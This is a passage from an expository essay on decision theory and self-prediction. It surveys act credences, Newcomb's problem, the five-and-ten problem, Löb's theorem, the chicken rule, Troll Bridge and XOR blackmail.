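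Jennie Louise has discussed another argument, that predicting an action means treating it as the result of forces outside the agent's control. If so, a friend who predicts your choice would also be denying your freedom, and Hájek sees no reason to think that. He also imagines that you read a file about an unnamed person's decision, conclude that she is 80% likely to accept a job, and then discover that the file is about you. On the strong thesis, if you are deliberating about that job, your credence should vanish even though you have just learned something.

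Decision theory might have no use for act credences, the probabilities an agent gives its own options, since walking is worth 10 whether the agent thinks its chance of walking is 20% or 90%. Hájek answers that in the accounts of Brian Skyrms and Frank Arntzenius, deliberating consists largely of revising these probabilities.

James Joyce, whose work Liu and Price examine, has a model of this kind. He distinguishes the act of walking from the decision to walk. An agent that controls whether it walks is certain that it will walk if it decides to, and that it won't if it doesn't. All its evidence about whether it will walk therefore comes from evidence about its decision. Suppose walking and taking the bus at first seem equally good, so the agent is equally confident of deciding on either. As it works out that walking is better, its confidence that it will decide to walk rises until it is certain,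 at which point it has decided.

With most subjects this would be wishful thinking, but Joyce, like Ismael, regards a decision as a self-fulfilling belief. The more strongly the agent believes it will decide to walk, the more evidence it has that it will. Joyce thinks this belief is never a reason to walk, because "I will probably do it, so I should" is always a fallacy. Act credences help explain how the decision comes about, but they don't affect the value of any option.

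Joyce also holds that a deliberating agent may ignore earlier evidence about what it is likely to do. If the agent has taken the bus on 80 of the last 100 mornings, the neighbour should consider this, but the agent need not.

### What counts as a credence

Joyce says he opposes the crowding-out thesis, but Liu and Price think his disagreement with its defenders is mostly verbal. Joyce counts a half-formed intention as a belief about what one will do. Frank Ramsey, who developed the betting account of credence in the 1920s, did not, because he thought beliefs respond to evidence about the world while intentions change it. Both would agree that half-formed intentions come in degrees, concern the agent's own actions, and aren't determined by earlier evidence about the agent's habits.

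Whether an agent can have act credences also depends on what we count as the agent. Liu and Price imagine a man whose phone estimates his choices from his restaurant bookings and shopping history. If the man and his phone together count as one agent, that agent has act credences even while the man is deliberating. Liu and Price doubt that the pair should count as one agent, because the phone bears no responsibility for what the man decides.

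Liu and Price's other paper, *Heart of DARCness* (2019), takes its title from Hájek's acronym for the thesis, "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences". Hájek had objected that, on this thesis, credences would vanish when deliberation begins and return when it ends, although standard theory lets them change only in response to evidence. Liu and Price reply that any reasoner who needs time to think has gaps like this in their credences. For example, Miss Marple was 75% confident until lunch that the butler did it. She has since found new evidence and is working out what it means. Saying she is still 75% confident would be misleading, and she has not yet reached a new figure.

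The comparison shows that gaps are not absurd, but it doesn't show that deliberation must create one. Miss Marple might keep her probability at 75% until she has finished thinking, or adjust it as she walks.

Liu and Price therefore add an argument from what philosophers call transparency. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you look out of the window rather than inspect your mind, so the question about your belief is transparent to a question about the weather. But if someone asks what you believed yesterday, you have to consult your memory. Richard Moran, whose account they follow, thinks actions work the same way. You normally answer "What am I going to do now?" by considering what would be best, and you learn what you will do by deciding.

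They illustrate this with a guest house owner who asks at breakfast whether you will have toast today and whether you expect to order it tomorrow. You answer the first question by deciding and the second by predicting. If her second question were instead whether you expect to order toast today, it would only repeat the first.

Liu and Price argue that transparency also fills a gap in Joyce's model. Imagine a coin with "the result is heads" written on one side and "the result is tails" on the other. Whichever side lands face up will be true, but we can still have evidence about the toss beforehand, and we aren't entitled to ignore it. So the fact that a decision makes itself true can't explain why a deliberating agent may ignore its record. Liu and Price instead say that the agent may ignore it because the agent is no longer answering a question that the record is evidence about.

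This is a good description of how people normally decide, but it doesn't support a general ban on act credences. It applies to agents that take responsibility for their choices, and Liu and Price grant that the thesis fails on broader uses of "agent" and "credence". An agent that only receives observations, computes and acts could record an estimate of its next action in one part of its memory while comparing the options in another, and some formal agents do predict their own actions. Hájek and Liu and Price still disagree about the agent that has taken the bus on 80 of 100 mornings. Hájek thinks it may use that record as evidence while it deliberates, whereas Liu and Price think it has set such evidence aside during that time.

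### Using a prediction of oneself

Vavova thinks that Hájek overlooks hard choices. Suppose she has kept 30% of her past resolutions to exercise and is now deciding whether to train for a marathon. If she believes that she will see it through, her belief goes against her evidence. If she believes that she probably won't, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to do it. She compares this with a marathon that admits runners by lottery, where she is sure to train but has a 30% chance of getting a place. A bookmaker should offer the same odds in both cases. But Vavova thinks she would be wrong to see the cases the same way, because whether she keeps training is up to her, unlike the result of the lottery.

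Vavova thinks deliberation complicates prediction but doesn't eliminate it. A smoker who is trying to quit should know how often people fail, because this tells him that he will need support. She suggests two ways to make the view precise, though she develops neither in detail. An agent might know that her chance of finishing the training is 30% and still be more confident than that, which would violate the usual principle that credences should match known chances. Or she might keep the 30% estimate but treat her record as weaker evidence than the lottery's odds. The second is easier to defend, because past resolutions are a less certain guide to the next one than the rules of a lottery are to the draw.

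In *Prediction and Decision*, Pamela Hieronymi separates predicting from deciding by the reasons a person uses. If a tennis player predicts that she will lose, her reason is that her opponent is better. If she decides to lose, her reason is something that favours losing, such as a bribe. She expects to lose in both cases, but the prediction answers the question of whether she will lose, which anyone could ask about her, while the decision answers the question of whether to lose, which only she can settle.

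On this account, an agent can answer both questions at once. Hieronymi imagines someone deciding whether to adopt a child. A close friend is confident that she will, and she trusts her friend's judgement, so she is confident too. But she does not yet see the reasons for adopting as sufficient, so she has not decided. As she comes to see them as sufficient, her trust in her friend grows.

This is a counterexample to the weak thesis as well as the strong one. Hieronymi argues that we can decide something that is already certain, because being certain is different from being beyond the influence of our decisions. If a genetic condition has a 30% chance of becoming fatal whatever the patient does, she can't decide the outcome even though it is uncertain. The adoption, however, is certain only because the decision is. This defence works for people who reason as Hieronymi describes, but certainty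 can still mislead an agent that works out the results of its options by formal proof.

Predictions about oneself can also be reasons for acting. Stephen White, in *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020), rejects a blanket ban on using them but argues for a limit. In one of his examples, which Hieronymi discusses, a man expects that he would say something cruel if he telephoned his mother on Mother's Day, so he writes to her instead. That seems reasonable. Another of White's characters, Pierre, expects that he will sooner or later betray a friend's secret, so he tells it now to impress people. White objects that Pierre is using his own weakness to gain something that a better person would have to give up. These cases show how to use a self-prediction, but they don't refute the crowding-out thesis, because both men are predicting later choices and the thesis's defenders allow such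 predictions.

### From the action to the slip

Now suppose the neighbour wrote "walk" or "bus" on the slip last night, and the agent believes that the slip matches what the agent will do. If the agent has a credence of 0.8 that the slip reads "walk", it must also have a credence of 0.8 that it will walk. On the strong thesis, the agent has no credence that it will walk, so it can have none about what is on the slip, even though the neighbour has already written it.

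If the neighbour is imperfect, the two credences differ, but each still determines the other. Let a be the agent's credence that it will walk, and let R be the probability that the slip is right, which is the same for either action. The slip reads "walk" with probability aR + (1 − a)(1 − R).

| Credence that it will walk | Credence that the slip reads "walk", if R = 1 | If R = 0.99 | If R = 0.6 |
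|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.892 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.6 |
| No act credence | anywhere from 0 to 1 | anywhere from 0.01 to 0.99 | anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 |

An agent without an act credence therefore knows almost nothing about what an accurate neighbour wrote. If the neighbour predicts poorly, the agent can at least say that the probability that the neighbour wrote "walk" is between 0.4 and 0.6. If it chose an exact figure in that range, it would be giving itself an act credence.

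Hájek thinks this spread is a serious problem for the thesis. If a man is choosing between holidays in Iraq and Italy, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, the thesis implies that he can have no credence that she will worry while he is still choosing. If he has a twin who always chooses as he does, he can have no credence about the twin's choice either. Liu and Price accept this consequence but find it harmless. If Miss Marple thinks that a guilty butler would kill again, she also suspends her view on whether there will be another murder while she works out whether the butler is guilty.

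On Joyce's view, as the agent becomes more confident while it is choosing that it will walk, it also becomes more confident that the slip reads "walk". Similarly, an agent in Newcomb's problem that leans towards taking one box would become more confident that the opaque box is full. An agent like Hieronymi's could have a credence about the slip before it decides, for instance because a trusted friend has told it what it will do.

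Levi draws the most radical conclusion, that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. He calls the predictor reliable in the sense that an agent forecast to take one box very probably will. Suppose 99% of forecasts of each kind are right. If 100 of 10,000 forecasts are for one-boxing, 99 of them are followed by one-boxing. Of the 9,900 forecasts of two-boxing, 1% are wrong, which adds another 99 one-boxers, so only half of all one-boxers find the million. If the forecasts are evenly split, 99% of one-boxers find it. The agent therefore needs a probability for each forecast to calculate what one-boxing is worth, and these probabilities also give it a probability for each of its own actions.

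This objection depends on how we state the predictor's accuracy. The usual calculation in favour of one-boxing starts from the probability that the forecast is right given each action, so it doesn't need a probability for the action itself. Levi himself accepts theories that rank options by the probabilities of their consequences given each option. Some textbooks define such a conditional probability as a ratio whose divisor is the probability of the action, so it is undefined if the action has no probability. But Ramsey thought we can have a degree of belief in one proposition given a second without having any degree of belief in the second, and Hájek, who rejects the crowding-out thesis, agrees.

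An agent must be careful not to assume that a prediction's accuracy is the same given the action as given the prediction. Suppose it believes that the slip is 99% likely to be right given either action, and also that either action is 99% likely given a slip that predicts it. It follows from equations that Rabinowicz gives that its credence in each action must be exactly 0.5. For example, suppose an agent walks on 900 of 1,000 mornings and takes the bus on the other 100, and a neighbour correctly predicts 99% of the walks and 99% of the bus rides. He writes "walk" 892 times and is right 891 times, or 99.9%, but he writes "bus" 108 times and is right only 99 times, or 92%.

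A causal agent, by contrast, calculates expected utility using the unconditional probability that the opaque box is full. It can choose without this probability in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing dominates. But the man who may meet Death in Damascus or Aleppo has no dominant option, and his better choice depends on how likely Death is to be in each city. If he has no credence about which city he will choose, he has no exact probability for where Death will be either.

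Even on the strong thesis, an agent can be 99% confident that its neighbour's slip will match its action while having no view about which word is on the slip. If the slip is 99% likely to be right when the agent walks and 99% likely to be right when it takes the bus, it is 99% likely to be right overall, whatever the agent's act credence is and even if it has none. The agent needs an act credence to reach a single probability of a match only if the neighbour predicts one action better than the other. If the neighbour's accuracy is 99% for walking and 90% for the bus, the probability of a match lies between 0.90 and 0.99, and an agent that settled on 0.95 would be committed to a credence of about 0.56 that it will walk.

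## What goes wrong when an agent becomes certain of its own action?

Hieronymi's chooser can be certain that she will adopt a child and still decide to do it, because she can still weigh the reasons for each option. Some formal agents lose this ability. Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, cares only about money, and becomes certain that it will take the $5. To discover its mistake, it must work out what it would get by taking the $10. Two common ways of doing this fail for an action the agent is certain it won't take.

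An evidential agent uses conditional probabilities, which the usual formula defines as a ratio:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

If the agent gives "I take the ten" a probability of 0, then "I take the ten and get $10" also has a probability of 0. The formula for conditional probability then gives 0/0, which is undefined. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that in a deterministic world, a sufficiently accurate description gives a probability of 0 to every action the agent won't take. Standard Bayesian theory makes this hard to avoid because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so an agent that meets this standard and knows its own source code must also know what it will do.

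If the agent has a little doubt about what it will do, the formula has a value, but that value isn't always sensible. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. For illustration, suppose the right path is worth 10 and the left path 5, but a damaged agent goes on to make mistakes that subtract 100. Since the agent goes right only when damaged, the formula gives going right an expected value of −90. An undamaged agent therefore goes left, although the right path would be better for it. Soares and Fallenstein add that if such an agent did take the better action, it would pay a significant sum to have itself reset.

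An agent can instead reason with material conditionals. "If I take the ten, I get nothing" then means "either I don't take the ten, or I get nothing", which is true if the agent doesn't take the ten. But "if I take the ten, I get a million dollars" is true for the same reason. The two statements don't contradict each other, because together they imply only that the agent won't take the ten. An agent that ranks its options by such statements could therefore justify any ranking. These statements are called spurious counterfactuals because they look like claims about what an action would cause, but are provable only because the agent doesn't take the action.

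### The five-and-ten problem

The most troublesome case is an agent that starts out uncertain and reasons its way to the wrong bill. In the version in *Embedded Agency*, the agent and its world are two short programs. The world, U, returns 10 if the agent takes the ten and 5 if it takes the five. The agent, A, has the source code of both programs and spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of this form:

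"If A takes the five, U returns x, and if A takes the ten, U returns y."

If the agent finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. If it searches for long enough, it will find such a proof and take the five, even though the ten pays more.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems that can prove statements about their own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. Writing □P for "P is provable", the theorem is:

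□(□P → P) → □P

We might expect a system to prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for every P, since this seems to require only that it trust its own proofs. Löb's theorem shows that it can do so only for statements it can prove anyway, unless it is inconsistent, in which case it proves everything. The proof of the theorem uses a sentence S, constructed to be equivalent to "if S is provable, then P":

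1. Suppose S is provable. Then the system can also prove that S is provable, and from these two results it can prove P.
2. We assumed that if P is provable, P is true. So if S is provable, P is true.
3. This conclusion is equivalent to S, so the system has now proved S.
4. Since S is provable, P follows from step 2.

In the five-and-ten problem, let P be "if A takes the five, U returns 5, and if A takes the ten, U returns 0". The agent's formal system can then reason as follows:

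1. Suppose P is provable.
2. The agent will find a proof that favours the five, and will take the five.
3. U will then return 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent won't take the ten, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. So if P is provable, P is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.

The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. It has made no logical error, and "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true as a material conditional, but only because the agent acted on it. Neither further thought nor experience will reveal the problem, because the proof is valid, so rechecking it only confirms it, and the agent gets the $5 it expected.

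Taylor's idea of a law helps explain what went wrong. An agent needs beliefs about the consequences of its actions that hold whatever policy it adopts, but the belief this agent relied on would be false if it took the ten. The agent based its choice on a statement that is true only given that choice.

Certainty about one's own action can also be harmless. A person offered the two bills knows that she will take the ten. If asked what would happen if she took the five, she may give an absurd answer, such as that she would have to be blind. *Embedded Agency* notes that this does no harm, because she still expects the five to be worse. Such thinking is harmful when the agent is certain it will take the worse option and has absurd beliefs about the better one. The robot that used FixDT compared all the self-fulfilling beliefs and adopted the best, whereas the proof-searching agent acts on the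 first suitable proof it finds, without comparing it with others.

### Which proof the agent finds first

The agent in that example is biased, because a proof can only ever lead it to take the five. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, studies a more even-handed agent. For each action, it tries the possible payoffs in a fixed order and keeps the first one that it can prove would follow. It then takes the action with the highest payoff it has kept. If the true payoffs are 5 and 10, and the agent settles ties in favour of the ten, his theorem gives these results:

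| First payoff tried for the five | First payoff tried for the ten | What the agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | the five |
| 10 | 0 | the five |
| 0 | 5 | the ten |
| 10 | 10 | the ten |

The agent takes the five whenever the first payoff it tries for the ten is lower than both 5 and the first payoff it tries for the five. In the top row, it tries 0 first for the ten. If it could prove that it won't take the ten, it could also prove "if I take the ten, I get 0", so it would keep that figure and take the five. A proof that it won't take the ten would therefore make its own conclusion true, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

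This argument requires the agent to know its own search order. If it didn't know that it would try 0 first, it couldn't prove that it would reject the ten. Benson-Tilsen concludes that this kind of self-knowledge is dangerous.

*Embedded Agency* warns that looking for short proofs first may not solve the problem, even though it is very easy to prove that the ten pays 10, because spurious proofs can be short too. Vladimir Slepnev's 2012 post *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes a world program that carries out a long calculation before it returns 10. The correct proof has to follow the whole calculation, while the spurious proof can ignore it and so may be much shorter. If the calculation ended in 0 instead of 10, the same spurious proof might lead the agent to take the five, which would then be the right choice.

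In Slepnev's main example, a separate program searches for a proof that the five is the better choice and gives it to the agent, which checks the proof and acts on it if it is valid. By Löb's theorem, the program finds such a proof, so the agent takes the five. A predictor could therefore make this agent choose badly by giving it a correct prediction with a valid proof.

These arguments don't require unlimited computing power. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited resources for writing and checking proofs.

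### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov proposed a remedy known as the chicken rule. Before the agent compares its options, it checks whether it can prove that it won't take one of them. If it can, it takes that option immediately. The agent then resembles Scriven's contrapredictive chooser, except that it defies its own proofs instead of another person's forecast.

A proof of "A won't take the ten" would cause A to take the ten, which would make the proved statement false. If the agent's formal system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, then no such proof exists. The agent therefore never has to carry out this threat, and it can't dismiss the ten by first proving that it won't take it.

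In Benson-Tilsen's model, the agent gets the same protection by trying the highest possible payoff first for every action, as in the bottom row of the table. If it could prove that it won't take some action, it could also prove that the action would bring this highest payoff. It would then choose an action for which it had such a proof. He shows that no other search order guarantees the best choice whatever the true payoffs are. His result assumes that the payoff depends only on the action and that the agent can prove each action's true payoff.

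An agent with the chicken rule can also handle a predictor that has read its source code. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev writes Newcomb's problem as a program that runs the agent's code twice, once to decide whether to fill the opaque box and once to find out which boxes the agent takes. The agent has the program's source code and can ask an oracle whether a given statement is provable.

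The agent can prove from the world program alone that taking one box brings $1,000,000 and taking both brings $1,000. Suppose it could also prove that taking one box brings $42. These two payoffs for taking one box contradict each other, so the agent could prove that it won't take one box. The chicken rule would then make it take one box, and its formal system would have proved something false. If the system is sound, the agent therefore finds only the correct payoffs and takes one box.

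The rule has several costs:

- The agent deliberately prevents itself from knowing what it will do.
- If the agent could rewrite its own code, it might delete the rule. Benson-Tilsen leaves open whether it would.
- The rule doesn't carry over easily to probabilities. In one framework that Benson-Tilsen discusses, an agent that takes any action with a probability of 0 may end up giving that action an infinitely small probability instead.
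- The rule protects only an agent that reasons about itself. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that always outputs "Low", although "High" would pay 3, "Med" 2 and "Low" 1. An outside evaluator can prove that the program won't output "Med". From this it can prove that outputting "Med" would bring 3, and it may recommend "Med" as the best choice.

A commenter on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* discusses a different remedy, which is to hide the agent's source code from the part of the agent that searches for proofs. This blocks Löb's argument, which depends on reasoning about what the agent will do when it finds a proof. But it also separates the agent from its world again, and an agent without its own source code can't use that code to recognise that a predictor is running a copy of it.

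### Forced exploration

An agent that learns from experience can avoid certainty by sometimes choosing at random. If it takes a random action with a small probability ε in every round (epsilon-exploration), it will eventually take the ten and see that it gets $10. This works only if the agent can't tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could treat exploration as a special case and continue to believe that the ten pays nothing on ordinary occasions.

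Exploration shows the agent what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes that action as a policy. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants someone who wouldn't steal. If the agent steals only as a rare random experiment, the interviewer may not foresee the theft, or may not think a single lapse worth punishing, so the agent could learn that stealing is profitable. But if it stole as a policy, the interviewer would know and wouldn't hire it.

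The same problem can make an agent choose wrongly in a version of Newcomb's problem. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that chooses between a five and a ten, and gets a large extra reward if a predictor expects it to take the five. The predictor knows exactly as much as the agent, so it can't foresee when the agent will explore. Whenever the agent explores, the prediction stays the same and the ten pays more than the five, so the agent settles on the ten and misses the large reward.

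The predictor could foresee the exploration if the agent and the predictor's copy of it used the same random numbers. A reply under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* similarly argues that, for copies more generally, random deviations work as intended only if all the copies' deviations are correlated, which is not very realistic when the copies are separate players in a game.

### Troll Bridge

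The chicken rule makes an agent take an action for a reason unrelated to whether the action is good. In *Troll Bridge*, Abram Demski describes a problem in which agents are penalized for this, and he credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a "dumb reason". Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10, and not crossing is worth 0.

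In the purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and its formal system is inconsistent. The agent takes whichever action it can prove has the highest payoff. This includes the chicken rule implicitly, because a proof that it won't cross would also give it a proof that crossing is worth 10. The agent's formal system can reason as follows:

1. Suppose the agent has proved that crossing is worth −10, and crosses anyway.
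2. By its own code, it crosses only if it has also proved a better payoff for crossing.
3. If crossing provably has two different payoffs, the system has proved that the agent won't cross. But the system can also verify that the agent does cross, so it is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing really is worth −10.
5. So if "crossing is worth −10" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it is provable.

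The agent doesn't cross the bridge. This isn't a bad choice for an agent that acts only on proofs, because no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so the agent can't prove that the bridge is safe. Demski objects to the agent's reasoning, which makes it certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed, when it should be unsure what would happen.

The mistake is more serious for an agent that can weigh risks. Suppose the agent crosses if it gives crossing a probability of 0 and stays if it gives staying a probability of 0. Otherwise, it crosses only if crossing has the higher expected value. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first rule. Now suppose the agent can prove that crossing is worth −10. Then crossing wouldn't have the higher expected value, so the agent could cross only because of the first rule, and the troll would blow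 up the bridge. Löb's theorem again gives the agent a proof that crossing is worth −10.

The agent refuses to cross however small the loss from the explosion. If the loss were only 0.000001, crossing would be worthwhile at any probability of success above about one in ten million, but the agent assigns success a probability of zero. Probabilistic reasoning does avoid some related problems. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noting that one obstacle based on Löb's theorem affects agents that must prove their actions meet some standard, but not agents that reason probabilistically. Probabilistic reasoning doesn't help at Troll Bridge, because the agent assigns probability 1 to everything it can prove.

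Random exploration doesn't solve the problem either, since the troll can also count a random crossing as dumb. Demski describes a learning agent that crosses safely for a long time, getting 10 each time. Eventually it finds the proof based on Löb's theorem and stops crossing. An agent that learns only from rewards, without logical reasoning, can avoid this. If it starts out confident enough that crossing is good, it crosses, gets 10 and keeps crossing.

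One commenter thought the agent's reasoning was sane. If the agent acts only on proofs, crossing would mean that it had proved itself consistent, which only an inconsistent system can do, so it should not cross. Demski answered with a chess example. A player sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She then reasons that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so she should not make the move. Demski later agreed that a player may reasonably expect further mistakes after a move that already looks bad. But he still thinks it is crazy to call a move bad only because mistakes would follow it, if she expects those mistakes only because the move is bad.

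His argument is stronger for the agent that weighs risks, because that agent's only reason to stay is its certainty that the bridge will explode, which rests entirely on the circular proof. An agent that acts only on proofs has an independent reason to stay, since it can't prove that the bridge is safe.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, which presents the problem without the story, attributes the mistake to the direction of the reasoning. The agent's proofs cause its action, but the argument supposes the action and works backwards to what the agent must have proved. An observer can reason this way. As another commenter on *Troll Bridge* notes, someone who knew the agent's source code and saw it step onto the bridge would be right to expect an explosion. But the agent is trying to find out what crossing would lead to, not what it would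 reveal about the agent's own reasoning.

Demski calls the result a catch-22, because an agent without the chicken rule is exposed to spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls, and an agent with the rule is exposed to Troll Bridge. He doesn't expect real trolls to be much of a concern, and accepts that the problem may be too hard. Newcomb's predictor is easier to deal with than the troll because it responds only to which boxes the agent takes, not to why. Slepnev's program meets both assumptions behind Benson-Tilsen's result. The logical version of Troll Bridge violates one, because the agent can't prove the actual payoff of crossing, and the probabilistic version violates the other, because the payoff depends on the agent's reasons.

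### Conditional probability without the ratio

The chicken rule and exploration both keep the agent from giving any of its options a probability of 0. An agent could instead give up the ratio formula, as Hájek recommends, and treat conditional probabilities as basic. It would then have a belief about how likely it is to get $10 given that it takes the ten, without calculating this from other probabilities.

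This belief still has to agree with the agent's other probabilities through the product rule, P(A and B) = P(B | A) × P(A). But if P(A) is 0, both sides are 0 whatever P(B | A) is. The agent can therefore be certain that it will take the five and still believe that it would get $10 if it took the ten. It also believes the material conditional "if I take the ten, I get nothing", but it doesn't use that to compare its options. It sees that the ten is better and takes it, so it was wrong about its own action.

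Demski claims, though not as a theorem, that an evidential agent of this kind can be immune to both the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge. This might work because both arguments rely on the step "if the agent has proved that this action leads to a bad outcome, it will expect a bad outcome from the action". If a proof of the material conditional doesn't fix the agent's conditional expectation, this step fails and Löb's theorem no longer applies.

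This freedom also allows absurd beliefs about an action with a probability of 0. The agent could consistently believe that it would get nothing if it took the ten. Something like experience or a good model of the world has to supply the right conditional probabilities. The freedom also disappears if the action has any positive probability. At Troll Bridge, if an agent gave crossing a 1% chance and was certain of the material conditional "if I cross, the bridge explodes", the product rule would require it to expect an explosion given that it crossed. For Demski's claim to hold, the agent must avoid proving that conditional, be certain that it won't cross, or break the product rule.

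### What an agent can know when a predictor has read its code

In Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, the agent knows its own source code and knows that the predictor runs that code. It can keep both beliefs. It can also prove that the prediction matches its action, because the world program runs the same code for both, and it can prove what it would get by taking one box or both. It can prove all of this without working out what it will do.

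Before it acts, the agent can't prove which action it will take or whether the opaque box is full, even though the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty. The box is full only if the agent takes only that box, so a proof that it is full would also prove that the agent won't take both. The chicken rule would then make the agent take both, and the box would be empty.

We can still use the argument about the $42 to prove that the agent takes one box, but that argument assumes that the agent's formal system is sound. By Löb's theorem, the system can't prove this about itself, so the agent can't complete the same argument. A predictor can assume that the system is sound, or run the program. So even if the agent and the predictor study the same source code, only the predictor can conclude what the agent will do. Taylor's agent couldn't predict itself because it ran out of time, but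 Slepnev's agent can't predict itself even though it can instantly find out whether any statement is provable.

The predictor has to hide its conclusion from the agent. If the agent accepted "you will take one box" as an axiom, it could prove that it won't take both, and the chicken rule would make it take both. Like the contrary box, an agent with this rule defies any prediction that it accepts as certain. Demski also describes a probabilistic version of the rule, in which the agent takes any action whose probability falls below some threshold. With a threshold of 2%, such an agent would take both boxes even if it believed only that it was 99% likely to take one.

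An agent with basic conditional probabilities could accept the prediction. It could be certain that it will take one box and that the box is full, and still believe that, given that it takes both, it gets only $1,000. But it must base this last belief on what it knows about how the predictor fills the box. If it believed this only because it had proved that it won't take both boxes, it could just as well believe that taking both would bring it nothing, or a billion dollars.

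## How should a predicted agent compare the actions open to it?

Suppose an agent bases its beliefs about each action on how the predictor fills the box rather than on a proof about its own choice. It still needs a rule for using those beliefs to choose an action. Taylor proposes subjective implication decision theory, in which the agent works out what its beliefs imply about the result of each action, then takes the action with the best result. The implications are subjective because they follow from the agent's own beliefs, which may be wrong.

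Suppose an agent faces the $5 and $10 bills and believes that it effectively runs on computer C, which controls a mechanical arm. It believes "if I choose the ten, C outputs 'ten'" and "if C outputs 'ten', the arm picks up the ten". Together, these beliefs imply that the agent gets $10 if it chooses the ten. By the same reasoning, it gets $5 if it chooses the five, so it takes the ten. It can make this comparison without knowing beforehand which bill it will choose.

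### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Taylor next adds a second computer, C′, with the same starting state and program as C. Each computer outputs "cooperate" or "defect". The agent gets 10 if C′ cooperates, and 1 more if C defects.

| | C′ cooperates | C′ defects |
|---|---|---|
| C cooperates | 10 | 0 |
| C defects | 11 | 1 |

Taylor's agent reasons as follows:

1. I effectively run on C, so if I cooperate, C cooperates.
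2. C′ starts in the same state as C, follows the same program, and sees the same things until the reward arrives. It therefore gives the same output as C.
3. So if I cooperate, both computers cooperate and I get 10.
4. By the same steps, if I defect, both defect and I get 1.

Taylor's agent cooperates because it considers what follows if it acts in a certain way, not what would happen if C's output alone changed, and its beliefs connect its action to both machines. A causal agent defects, because C and C′ are separate machines and changing the output of one would not change the other. If the output of C′ is held fixed, defecting always brings 1 more than cooperating.

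Cooperation depends on step 2. If C′ were a simple device that always cooperates, the agent could no longer infer anything about C′ from its own action. It would then expect 10 from cooperating and 11 from defecting, so it would defect.

In Newcomb's problem, the belief "the hidden prediction equals my action" replaces step 2. This belief and the rule for filling the opaque box together imply that the agent gets $1,000,000 by taking only the opaque box and $1,000 by taking both, so the agent takes only the opaque box.

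The dominance argument for two-boxing compares the payoffs of the two actions under the same prediction, for example $1,000,000 for taking one box with $1,001,000 for taking both. But the agent believes it can't get $1,001,000, because it would have to take both boxes after the predictor had forecast that it would take one. The agent's decision rule compares only the outcomes it believes are possible, which are $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both.

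A commenter thought agents who don't regard their actions as determined would take both boxes. Taylor replied that her agents take one, because they believe the contents of the box follow logically from their choice.

The rule gives a clear answer only if the agent is certain that the prediction matches its action. If the predictor is 99% accurate, "if I take only the opaque box, I get a million" no longer follows from the agent's beliefs. Taylor notes that her rule is ambiguous when the agent has only partial knowledge. The obvious extension is to weigh each outcome by its probability given the action, but evidential decision theory already does this.

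### XOR blackmail

A commenter asked Taylor how her rule differed from evidential decision theory, and what it would do in a case called XOR blackmail. In the usual version, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of these statements is true:

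- She has no termites, and she will pay.
- She has termites, and she will not pay.

"XOR" is short for "exclusive or", which means one or the other but not both. If the letter arrives and she pays, the first statement must be true, so she has no termites and loses only $1,000. If she refuses, the second must be true, and she loses $1,000,000. Taylor confirmed that her agent pays.

The homeowner's beliefs are correct and she can test them, since she can pay or refuse and then inspect the house. But paying doesn't remove termites. It affects only when she gets letters, as we can see by supposing that 1% of houses have termites:

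| | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| She pays when asked | gets a letter and loses $1,000 | gets no letter and loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| She refuses when asked | gets no letter and loses nothing | gets a letter and loses $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

Refusers therefore do better by $990 on average. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction determines how much money is in the box, so an agent benefits from being expected to take only one box. The blackmailer's prediction determines only who gets a letter. Taylor's rule treats the two cases alike because in both the agent learns something about the world from its own action. A homeowner who chose her policy before any letter arrived would refuse, so the rule is dynamically inconsistent here, as it is in counterfactual mugging.

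Taylor first presented the rule as an advance on earlier theories. After this exchange, she agreed that it was quite similar to evidential decision theory and changed her text to say so. In a later note, she added that the rule, like the proof-searching agents it resembles, is vulnerable to spurious counterfactuals unless the agent adopts something like the chicken rule.

### A robot that reads its own code

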